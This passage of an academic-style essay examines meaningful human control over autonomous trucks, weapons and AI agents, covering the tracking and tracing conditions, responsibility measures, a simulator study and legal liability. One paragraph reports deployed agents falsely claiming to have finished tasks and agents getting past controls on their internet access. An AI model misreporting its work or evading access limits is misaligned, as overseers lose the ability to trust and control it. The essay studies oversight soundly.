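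The threshold for responsiveness matters a great deal in the truck case. A defect that appears once in a million trips might be rare enough for the truck to pass. But it would be strange to apply the same threshold whether the defect was impossible to repair or would take a week to fix. How much responsiveness is enough therefore depends partly on what people could have done to improve it, which is already a question about fault.

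### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects because of her role. In cases like the drunk driver's, tracing meant following one person's blame back to an earlier choice. Here it can lead from the system to a programmer, a manager or a commander.

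The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for what it does. Suppose a fleet of trucks responds well to pedestrians, traffic laws and the weather. Its programmers know exactly where it might fail, but assume that the haulage company will answer for any accident. The company's managers accept this, but poor training has led them to think the trucks can cope with anything. The trucks meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case and say that it arguably contains a responsibility gap.

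That conclusion is doubtful. The managers are ignorant because somebody did not train them properly, and if that person had reason to suspect the training was inadequate, the ignorance is culpable. When tracing fails, blame will probably be hard to assign, but this does not prove that nobody is to blame.

Conversely, a system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose one engineer knows that the truck brakes only for people on painted crossings and that others will rightly blame her if it hits someone elsewhere, but releases it anyway. There is clearly someone to blame for such a collision, but that does not make pedestrians any safer.

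A system can also behave badly while meeting both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

### Four properties for designers

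An engineer cannot build a system directly from these two conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties closer to engineering practice and illustrates them with a self-driving car and a program that scores job applicants from video interviews.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle's automation is designed to work. The moral version adds the conditions in which people ought to use the system. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but they ought not to. With a hiring program, an employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants may care about how they present themselves, so the designers have to consult both before they set the domain's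 limits.

People and the automation should also have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the software is steering while the software is set to treat the driver as in charge. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the program need to use the same definition of "teamwork".

The third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to control it. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but if he only signs off on the program's scores, he is not in a good position to act on that responsibility. The truck's supervisor had authority over eight trucks but could watch perhaps two.

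Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions with human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of her responsibility when she makes it. Investigators should also be able to easily trace a harmful outcome to the decisions that led to it, which requires people to log those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

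A mixed group of engineers, philosophers and designers brainstormed these properties, so they are best treated as a checklist whose value other researchers still have to test. A company could satisfy the third by taking away the supervisor's stop button, which would bring her authority into line with her ability, but then nobody could stop the truck. The rule works only if somebody else gets the authority she loses and the means to use it.

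### Whose reasons, and of what kind

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the tracking condition. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

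Motivating and normative reasons can differ, sometimes with fatal results. Suppose a manager sets the trucks to drive fast through a street because he wrongly believes it is closed to pedestrians. A truck that tracked his motivating reasons would speed up, while one that tracked the normative reasons would slow down for the people in the road. Several writers on meaningful human control had explained tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which Veluwenkamp thinks is a mistake. According to the theories of responsibility behind the account, an addict with irresistible cravings lacks control because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. She has plenty of motivating reasons, so those theories must be about normative ones.

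He seems right about this, but it creates a problem in the case of the unlawful attack. The commander's wish for an advantage does not make the attack right, so on Veluwenkamp's reading her weapon fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. Yet she is clearly to blame. If tracking concerns good reasons, people can be responsible for what a system does even when it fails the tracking condition.

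Veluwenkamp reaches a related conclusion by another route. Some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarianism is an example, since it tells everyone to produce as much happiness as possible. His argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
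2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are supposed to be the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part. The danger to the pedestrian is as much a reason for the designer as for the operator, so a truck that responds to it does not respond to one of them in particular.
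4. The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

A defender of the account could reject that view, but many people accept some version of it. She could instead return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but the theories of responsibility would then no longer support the account. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. The tracking condition would then be a standard for how the system ought to behave, and only the tracing condition would determine who was responsible.

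Baum and colleagues defend a version of the second premise, on which a system's reasons can belong to a particular person because of her role. A professor's reason to make time for her students is hers because she supervises them, even if it rests on values that everyone shares. This is plausible, but then the role identifies the responsible person, whether or not the system tracks anything. People mostly ask who is responsible after a system has failed to respond to a reason it should have responded to. A condition that the system failed to meet is unlikely to identify that person, so Veluwenkamp's solution is better.

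### A gap in control

If tracking and tracing serve different purposes, meaningful human control may not mainly be a way to close responsibility gaps. Baum and colleagues adopt the view that the task is to close a *control gap*. On this view, designers should build systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, which is a separate task from finding someone to blame for a harm. Veluwenkamp likewise notes that even without responsibility gaps, designers would need meaningful human control to make sure that the right person has control.

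The original truck case supports this view, because it has no responsibility gap but the trucks are still more dangerous than they should be. In the version where a truck learns to cut corners after everyone has taken proper care, there may be nobody to blame. But if the remaining risk was worth taking, the lack of anyone to blame is no reason to redesign the truck.

However, a control gap cannot be the whole problem. A fleet might reach an acceptable level of risk with no human watching it, and the pedestrian's family would still want to know who decided what was acceptable. Someone has to make that decision and answer for it. Designers can identify what to fix by looking at the control gap, but questions about responsibility concern the people who set the standard and those who failed to meet it.

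### Control before and during the act

Several writers on weapons think that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks a commander keeps enough control if she follows a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before she launches the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close to the act in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are sufficient, because before deploying the weapon a commander would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to follow the law where it will be used, its protection against hacking and the training of its operators.

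Eggert goes further against real-time control, arguing that control after activation may be incompatible with autonomy. If someone has to steer a weapon to its target, the weapon is not choosing the target. But this shows only that a system cannot be autonomous in a choice that a human makes for it. A human can have the power to interrupt a system without making its choices. An employee who works alone all day still makes her own decisions, even though her manager could call her back. Likewise, a weapon could choose among targets while its commander can still recall it.

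The power to recall an automated system is of little use if people don't have time to exercise it. The operator of the Uber test car could have taken the wheel at any point, but the alert came too late to help her. When events move that fast, any control people have must come mostly from earlier decisions.

Wood (2025) thinks that such decisions can be enough, because limits set beforehand can make a system an extension of its user's will. This is persuasive when the limits settle everything that matters, as when a company lets its trucks drive only inside an empty, fenced yard, where their route makes little difference. But the argument is less persuasive if the system still has important choices to make within the limits. A hammer extends its user's will because it adds no choices, whereas a truck that learns to cut corners close to the kerb may stay within every limit its company set and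 still do something the company would never have wanted. The company chose to run a risk, as Himmelreich says of the commander who sends out a patrol, but saying that it willed the result is an exaggeration.

Baum and colleagues show how much an AI agent can do within the limits. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, sorting dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. If she approved every action, she might as well do the work herself. Instead, before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and duties it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda.

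Suppose the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting it turns down in one week, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Yet most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising her students and would have objected to this pattern, although she might have accepted each decision. Baum and colleagues draw on a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which bear on a single action, such as a reason to brake now, and *distal* reasons, such as a plan to get home safely. Someone who checks actions one at a time can easily miss the distal reasons, so she has to write down as many as she can in advance.

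This is a good answer to the view that control means approving each act. But the research leader discovers the pattern only after some students have gone without supervision. She can apologise and offer them new appointments, whereas a haulage company that revises its agenda after a collision cannot undo the harm to the pedestrian. Baum and colleagues suggest testing an agenda in simulations first, and say that people should not deploy high-risk agents until the framework's technical requirements can be met. Advance testing has to catch more problems when the possible harm is harder to reverse.

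Meaningful human control also requires that the limits set on a system hold. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task when they had not. OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their internet access before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In such cases, Baum and colleagues would hold the provider answerable if the user had set a reasonable agenda and checked it conscientiously. They also warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the system does.

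Neither Eggert's view nor Wood's supports a single rule about timing. Limits set in advance may be enough for a short mission in an empty area, but not for Sparrow's aircraft if the soldiers surrender after it has taken off and its software does not treat that as a reason to stop. In that case, someone needs to be able to learn that the situation has changed and to recall the aircraft. If neither is possible, the commander should not launch it on that mission.

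### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

How much control a supervisor has is partly an empirical matter. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the action that the person and the machine together produce, and p(z) is the probability of each possible action. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains after accounting for everything the machine did. Douer and Meyer attribute that remainder to the human, so the fraction is the human's share, from 0 to 1.

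If the machine only gives a recommendation Y and the person makes the final decision X, the formula becomes Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose the truck's software recommends stopping in half of all doubtful situations and driving on in the other half, and the supervisor, who makes the decision, follows both recommendations equally often. She then stops the truck half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit.

| How often she follows the software | H(X given Y), in bits | Her share |
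|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0% |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 100% |

Her share in the third row is 47% rather than 10% because the formula measures how hard it is to predict her decisions from the software's recommendations, not how often she overrules them.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. The operator's share depends mostly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. Her share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good at this as she is, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. If they are equally good, her share is roughly 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, since she has little reason to follow a poor machine's recommendations.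 Her share also rises if she and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because she then has reason to distrust even an accurate recommendation.

Her share is also the same whether the weapon fires only with her approval or fires unless she objects. That result depends on the model ignoring time. An operator with two seconds to object is in a much worse position than one whose silence stops the attack. Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has information independent of the machine's. The last assumption fails for a supervisor who sees the road only through the truck's cameras.

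The formula does not distinguish good influence from bad. A supervisor who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. One who checked every situation carefully and always agreed with the software would have a share of 0%, the same as one who approved everything without looking. But the careful supervisor would have overruled a mistake, and being ready to do so is a large part of control.

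### Measuring control as drivers feel it

Control also includes how much control a person feels they have, which only that person can report. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers did with how much control and responsibility they felt they had. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. On each drive of about 100 seconds, they overtook slower vehicles on a two-way road.

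Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation pushing. In *traded control*, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel hard enough and resumed after the driver relaxed. During every automated drive, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10 about, among other things, whether they had sufficient control, felt responsible, and felt that the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues based several of these statements on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose.

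Under shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster and kept further from a collision. Part of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers identified the driver's first response, which differed between the two modes. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood her, as George and colleagues had predicted. Participants wrote that they felt less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to intend something different, and that gentle guidance in the direction they wanted helped.

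George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions were associated with higher ratings for sufficient control. Perhaps drivers who felt secure watched less closely, or perhaps they took longer to react when they could see that they had time. The study's data don't show which explanation is right. Because the participants were few and similar in age and background, George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not generalise to other drivers.

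### Which kind of responsibility the measurements could support

Douer and Meyer say their measure concerns causal responsibility, averaged over many future events. It therefore cannot show who is to blame for one collision, but it can support or weaken an excuse. Because they assume a perfectly rational operator, it gives the share of causal responsibility that a conscientious supervisor could be expected to have. If that share is 5%, a supervisor who seldom changes the outcome has a good excuse. But if it is 50% and her actual share is zero, she may have been approving everything without looking.

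The measure is much less informative about defensive harm. A supervisor asleep beside the stop button has no influence on what the truck does, so her share is zero, but a colleague may still push her aside to reach the button. Whether the push is permissible depends on whether moving her would save the pedestrian now, which an average over many trips cannot show.

A criminal court could not convict a supervisor based on an average, because it would need to know what she knew and did on the day in question. The average could be stronger evidence against her employer. Suppose a company calculates that its supervisors can affect almost nothing, and then tells a regulator that they are the main protection against accidents. If a truck kills someone in a way that a working safeguard would have prevented, the calculation helps to prove that the company knew its safeguard did not work.

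Ratings like those in the driving study are evidence about a person's awareness, which is part of the tracing condition. A driver who does not feel responsible for a car she has a duty to supervise may need better training, or a car that makes her role clearer. But people can feel in control when they are not, and the slow drivers' high ratings are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Even if a driver said she had felt fully in control, a prosecutor would still have to show that she had enough time to steer away.

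## What each kind of responsibility asks of the design

Most policies on military AI call for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" without specifying what human involvement is meant to achieve. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that such policies need a careful taxonomy of human roles before anyone can act on them. Davidovic's taxonomy separates the purposes of human involvement, its types, and its targets (the things a policy governs). According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, these distinctions help designers decide where to place people and what information to give them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) lists four purposes: safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity, and institutional stability. The types include control, judgment, deliberation, and preserving people's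 intentions or values.

Attributing responsibility covers three purposes: blame, defence and punishment. A haulage company might want a supervisor whom others can fairly blame, a truck that nobody has to crash to save a pedestrian, or evidence that would let a court convict the right person. Some of the requirements for blame come from published work on delegation, and some of those for punishment from work on war crimes. The requirements for defence are inferences, mainly from McMahan's conditions for liability.

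### Conditions for fair blame

In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Christopher Miller and Richard Freedman ask when a person may responsibly leave a machine to work unattended. They answer that she needs enough knowledge, awareness, authority and time to keep it from operating where the risk is unacceptable. Applied to the truck's supervisor, this suggests four requirements:

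- Information: her screen shows which truck is in trouble and what is in its path.
- Time: the alert comes early enough for an ordinary trained person to understand it and act.
- Authority: she can stop a truck without asking anyone, and keeps her job if the alarm turns out to be false.
- Competence: she has practised stopping trucks and knows where the software tends to fail.

If she lacks any one of these through no fault of her own, she has at least a partial excuse, however good the other three are. For example, an excellent screen does not help someone who has to phone the manager before pressing the button.

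Miller and Freedman also propose an ethical version of "neglect tolerance", a robotics measure of how long a robot can go without human attention before its performance drops below a set level. Their version replaces performance with the probability of a serious wrong, such as killing a civilian. Designers list the possible wrongs, estimate how the probability of each changes while nobody is watching, and set an acceptable limit. A person may then leave the machine alone for as long as the risk stays within that limit. Their worked example is a woman who wants to run a robot vacuum while she is out but worries about her hamster.

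Miller and Freedman think a trained user who keeps within a reasonable limit is not to blame if someone still dies. If the operator cannot know what the machine will do, they think her superior must decide whether to deploy it and should bear the responsibility. Both points seem right, but a lot depends on how the limit measures risk. If a trip takes half an hour, the chance that the truck's fault appears during any particular 45 seconds is one in 40 million, so almost any limit would let the supervisor look away for that long unless it covered the whole fleet. A manager who sets a careless limit cannot use it as an excuse.

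The information requirement is hardest to meet when software decides what to report to the supervisor. Davidovic discusses agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps and decide when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule for when the agent must ask, but the model still has to interpret it. A supervisor who relies on such an agent could be attentive and still not know about a danger. Engineers therefore need to test the alerts separately from the driving, because a truck that usually drives well may still be bad at detecting when it needs help.

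### Making defensive harm unnecessary

A bystander may injure someone to save the pedestrian only if no less harmful means would work as well. Designers can therefore do most about defensive liability by providing a less harmful means, such as a stop that works while the truck is still heading for the pedestrian. If the courier can pull a lever that cuts the power and applies the brakes, nobody needs to force the truck into a wall with the courier inside. The lever should not depend on the software that has just failed.

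Who can reach the stop button also matters. A button in the control room is no use if the supervisor is dealing with another truck. A button on the outside of the truck would help bystanders but also thieves, and a sudden halt on a motorway could kill the people behind. Giving access to couriers and the police may be a fair compromise. Engineers can test this arrangement by producing the fault on a closed track and checking whether someone within reach of the button can stop the truck before it hits a dummy.

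Remote staff are a poor substitute for an emergency stop on the vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between the company's robotaxis and its remote assistants in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres during the round trip to an assistant abroad, and further while the assistant thinks. Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not drive it, so the car itself has to make any emergency stop.

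People who take on a risk should also be told about it. On McMahan's account, the conscientious driver is liable partly because she could foresee that driving might endanger someone, and Kauppinen adds that a liable person must have had reasonable alternatives. A company should therefore tell couriers what the truck will do in an emergency and let them refuse the trip. However, a courier who knows the risk and accepts it may become more liable than one who knew nothing. A company could try to exploit this by handing out a leaflet and then programming its trucks to sacrifice couriers. But a courier who will lose his job if he refuses still has no reasonable alternative.

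No stop always works, so some risk will remain. If the truck can neither stop nor avoid everyone, its software will determine who is endangered, even if nobody planned for that. Designers should choose a rule for who bears this risk beforehand and publish it, whether it is Kauppinen's default of putting more on users or another rule. A regulator is better placed than the company to approve the rule, because the company has a reason to favor users, who are its customers, over pedestrians.

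### Duties, standards and records for punishment

A criminal court needs to know what each person had to do, how well they had to do it, and what they knew at the time. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe what happens when these things are unclear. An autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The commander says she could not have predicted the weapon's bizarre perceptual error. The people who oversaw the weapon say their role was limited, and the engineers say nobody could have tested it in every possible battle. If prosecutors cannot prove that any of them had the intent or knowledge the crime requires, the court cannot convict anyone.

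Some writers would make the state pay for all the damage instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that state compensation cannot replace a conviction. A design that guarantees compensation may therefore not help a prosecutor at all.

Three requirements for the haulage company can be inferred from what has to be proved in court. The company should assign duties before the trucks go out, including approving updates, setting the number of trucks per supervisor, and checking that alerts arrive in time. There should be a standard of care that the people with these duties know about. The company should also keep records of what the tests showed, who read the results, when each alert arrived, and what the supervisor was doing at that moment. These records are more convincing if the company cannot alter them.

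The standard is often missing. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles about their remote assistants. Markey's office (2026) found that delays between vehicle and assistant varied across the companies, which suggested that each was setting its own limit for dangerous delay. Markey said he would introduce a bill with standards for delays, for the location and qualifications of assistants, and for reporting. Until a standard for delays exists, a manager can say that the industry had not been given a limit.

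A legal standard also protects a manager who follows it from punishment, even if the standard is too lax. A manager who stays within the legal limit on trucks after reading reports that it is unsafe may be blameworthy but not punishable. Eggert makes a similar point about the laws of war, which permit some killings that are morally wrong, such as the unintended killing of civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim.

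Some military writers would settle duties in advance by replacing control with command. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that people will supervise more robots as the robots become more autonomous. In "mission command", which many Western armies claim to practise, a commander states her intent, sets the acceptable risk and leaves the details to her subordinates. Under Australian military doctrine, she has responsibility, authority and accountability. An earlier paper, *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes "advance control directives" to enable moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons.

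A signed, dated directive would be good evidence of what the commander wanted, but weaker evidence that the machine did it. Davidovic points out that an agent told to "maintain air superiority" over an area turns this into goals of its own and reorders them as conditions change. The more it does so, the less the commander's intention explains the result. A prosecutor could still charge her with recklessly using an agent she knew might misread her orders.

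### Three functions of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini think human control over a weapon is meaningful only if it fulfils three functions. The person in control must be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents malfunctions from leading to attacks on civilians or excessive damage. She must be an "accountability attractor", whose control secures the legal conditions for criminal responsibility. She must also be a "moral agency enactor", so that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

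Preventing failures matters most for defensive harm. Testers have made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person who notices such a mistake can stop the weapon before anyone has to harm someone to stop it. Because she can stop it, others have a reason to blame her if she notices and does nothing.

The design serves punishment by ensuring that someone can be held accountable for harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the operator to have enough control for a conviction to be just, but a careless designer could make her accountable without giving her that control, a position known as a moral crumple zone.

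The main point of keeping moral decisions with people is to respect the person under attack, even when the attack is lawful and nothing malfunctions, so it does not primarily serve blame, defence or punishment. It also helps with answerability, since a person who made the decision can explain her reasons to the victim's family. Eggert doubts that human control guarantees respect, because people are capable of extreme cruelty, and a sadist may fully understand the value of a life.

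Her doubt is reasonable, but people can also refuse to go along with a machine. She retells the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported an American missile launch. He judged it a false alarm and disobeyed military protocol, which may have prevented a nuclear war. A machine that follows its program can't reconsider in this way. But Petrov needed time to doubt the report, and a two-second alert doesn't give a supervisor that time.

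Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a strict default for human control of weapons, in which a human chooses the targets, perhaps from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that depend on what the weapon does, where it does it, and how it works. For example, if a system only shoots down incoming shells in a well-structured setting, a human with the power to override it is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept that for a weapon that searches for people to attack, and a weapon that learns or loiters would normally need more control.

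Rules of this kind would suit prosecutors because everyone would know the standard beforehand. A similar rule for trucks might require someone to approve each update before it takes effect if the truck learns while it drives and shares the road with pedestrians. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control of the weapon to fulfil all three functions in every case. A truck company can reasonably divide them among an automatic brake that catches failures, a director who is accountable for staffing, and a legislature that decides how much risk pedestrians should bear.

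### Harms as human omissions

Eggert suggests that control matters for responsibility mainly because it turns harms caused by machines into harms that people wrongly fail to prevent. If nobody could have stopped the truck, the collision may be only a malfunction. If the supervisor could and should have stopped it, her failure to do so is an omission, and people can be to blame for omissions. With the principle that "ought implies can", her argument runs roughly as follows:

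1. A person in control of a system ought to prevent some of the harms it would otherwise cause.
2. If she fails to prevent one of them and has no adequate excuse, the harm is her wrongful omission.
3. She ought to prevent a harm only if she can.
4. Control therefore turns a machine's harm into her wrongful omission only if she was able to intervene.

Eggert concludes that people must keep the ability to intervene, even if this sacrifices some of the speed that makes automation attractive. She acknowledges that the proposal also needs an account of when they should intervene.

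Because "ought" implies "can", a company cannot make its supervisor blameworthy just by writing a duty into her contract. If the alert comes 0.2 seconds before the collision, she has no duty to prevent it at that point, whatever she signed. But "can" should mean more than physical ability. A supervisor who is busy with one truck is physically able to press the stop button for another, but has no reason to think she should. If two trucks head for pedestrians at once, she can save either person but not both, and she does not wrong the one she fails to save. The test should be whether she could reasonably have stopped this truck, given what she knew and what else needed her attention.

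People can also make themselves or others unable to act. A supervisor who misses the alarm because she is wearing headphones could have taken them off before her shift. The manager who gave her eight trucks could have left her with two. Both cases still involve an omission, but it happened earlier, and in the second case it was the manager's. This extends Eggert's proposal to machines that nobody can interrupt, because somebody could have tested them properly or declined to deploy them. It also weakens Eggert's conclusion, since people can be responsible for an omission without being able to intervene at the last moment.

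A supervisor's failure to act matters for defensive harm only while someone else could still reach the stop button and save the pedestrian. Criminal courts generally punish a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act, which is another reason to assign duties in advance.

### Two trucks or eight

A simple calculation shows how much the manager's decision changed what the supervisor could do. Suppose that each truck raises an alert every 600 seconds on average, that each alert takes her 45 seconds, and that she reacts in time to 80% of dangerous alerts when she is free. Then:

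share of time busy = number of trucks × 45 / 600

share of harms prevented = 0.80 × (1 − share of time busy)

With two trucks, she is busy 15% of the time and prevents 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of harms. With eight, she is busy 60% of the time and prevents 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every dangerous fault triggers an alert, and the truck will injure someone unless she stops it.
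- Dangerous alerts come at random times and look like routine ones, so she cannot tell which to deal with first.
- If a dangerous alert comes while she is busy, she always gets to it too late.
- She deals with every alert in the end, and each takes the same time however tired she is.
- Her 80% success rate when free does not depend on the number of trucks.

The last assumption could be wrong in either direction. Eight trucks may exhaust her, but with two she has nothing to do 85% of the time, and attention fades during long periods of monitoring. The assumption about routine alerts matters even more, because a better screen could save more people than a smaller workload. If her screen reliably ranked alerts by urgency and she could drop a routine one immediately, she might prevent up to 80% of harms even with eight trucks.

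On the original assumptions, 100 dangerous faults would turn out like this:

| | Two trucks | Eight trucks |
|---|---|---|
| She stops the truck | 68 | 32 |
| She is busy with another alert | 15 | 60 |
| She is free but reacts too late | 17 | 8 |

The manager becomes more to blame as the load rises. With two trucks, 17 of the 32 harms per 100 faults happen while the person monitoring them is free, so an investigator should ask what she was doing, although nobody always reacts in time. With eight trucks, she is free during only 8 of the 68 harms. The extra trucks add 36 harms per 100 faults, and the manager is to blame for that added danger if they knew about it or should have worked it out. The developer is no less to blame for leaving the fault in the software, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

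Defensive liability hardly changes. The manager becomes more responsible for the threat, but harming the manager while the truck is approaching the pedestrian would not usually stop it. Pushing the supervisor aside would help only if somebody else were free to press the button. More can be done in defence in the weeks before a collision, while the overloaded fleet is still on the road. If a regulator grounds the trucks, the company loses money but has little basis for complaint, because it is responsible for the danger and grounding them would avert it.

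Liability to punishment changes only as far as the evidence allows. A log showing that the supervisor was free and watching a film when the alert came could support a charge of endangerment against her, but if she was busy with another truck, the log would give her a good defence. It is still hard to convict the manager of causing a particular death, because the chance that a load of two trucks would have prevented any one of the 68 harms, calculated as before, is (68 − 32) / 68, or about 53%. A legal limit on the load would avoid that problem. On these figures, a regulator who wanted supervisors to prevent at least 60% of harms could permit three trucks (62%) but not four (56%).

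A limit on the number of vehicles per assistant would not suit every company, though. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars each. If those cars raised alerts as often as the trucks do, each assistant would have more than three people's work. An assistant would be busy only 15% of the time if each car needed 45 seconds of help about once every three and a half hours. A better standard would limit how busy assistants are, or how long a vehicle waits for an answer.

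### Where the requirements conflict

A company can satisfy the requirements for punishment in a way that is unfair to the supervisor. It puts her formally in charge of eight trucks, has her accept responsibility in advance, and logs everything she does. A prosecutor can then identify her, show that she had a duty, and consult a complete record, but in most collisions she could have done nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a similar danger with weapons. As attacks get faster, the person supervising them has only an illusion of control, and people are more inclined to trust a machine when their only role is to override decisions it has already made. The remedy is to give legal duties to whoever controls the budget and staffing, even though that person is less directly involved in the crash and harder to investigate.

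A fast automatic stop creates a different conflict. Suppose a new brake prevents 95 of the 100 harms and acts too quickly for a human to take part. If the company has tested it carefully and nobody could have improved it, there may be no one to blame for the other five. With a supervisor and two trucks there would be 32 harms, and she might be at fault in at most 17 of them. It would be perverse to let trucks hit 27 more people so that somebody might be to blame for some of the collisions.

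More human control can also make a safe system worse. If the supervisor could release the brake and wrongly did so in one case out of ten, the truck would hit nine or ten more people. One solution is to let her apply the brake when the software has not, but not to let her release it when the software has applied it. She can then prevent some of the failures without adding many new ones. This works less well on a motorway, where stopping may be dangerous.

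Supervisors may stop reporting near misses if they expect a prosecutor to read the reports, and the company then loses its best warning of a serious fault. A manager may also avoid measuring the workload, because the figures would show that the manager knew it was too high. A legislature could protect voluntary reports from use in court, make automatic logs compulsory, and treat a missing log as an offence in itself.

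### Fewer harms or someone to blame

The case for accepting a responsibility gap is simple when the system that creates it is much safer. Before anyone knows whom a truck will hit, every pedestrian has reason to prefer the brake that fails five times to the supervisor who fails 32 times. The families of the brake's five victims might have no one to blame, but choosing the supervisor so that someone can be blamed would mean 27 more deaths.

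Critics can reply that the choice is rarely just between a human and a machine. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects contrasting human error with machine error. She argues that the real concern is complex systems in which sensors, algorithms and people depend on one another. If so, the right comparison is between whole systems, and a truck with both a brake and an alert supervisor may be safer than a truck with only one of these. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine that outperforms people on average may still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have avoided.

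Safety can also get worse when nobody expects to be blamed. The brake's advantage would disappear if careless updates raised its failure rate from five in a hundred to more than 32. The company that makes the updates may also produce the failure figures, so someone outside it has to check them. Someone at the company also has to be accountable for them.

These replies show that a responsibility gap for a particular collision is acceptable only if someone is responsible for the decision to rely on the machine, not that anyone should reject the brake. Davidovic suggests a similar minimum for weapons: human judgement must be one of the main things people would cite to explain and justify an outcome. She thinks that agents which combine battlefield data and reinterpret their orders do not meet this minimum, so armies cannot justifiably use them in lethal operations, though she considers a ban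 unrealistic. A brake with one fixed purpose could meet it, because if the brake fails and a pedestrian dies, a director can explain why the company relied on it, what the tests showed, and what the drawbacks of the alternative were.

The entries in the table are inferences from the conditions for each kind of responsibility, applied to the truck.

| Kind | Requirement | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
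| Blame | Information, time, authority and competence to intervene | Could an ordinary trained person in her place have stopped the truck, with her workload and her screen? | The company gives a supervisor eight trucks and blames her for a late reaction |
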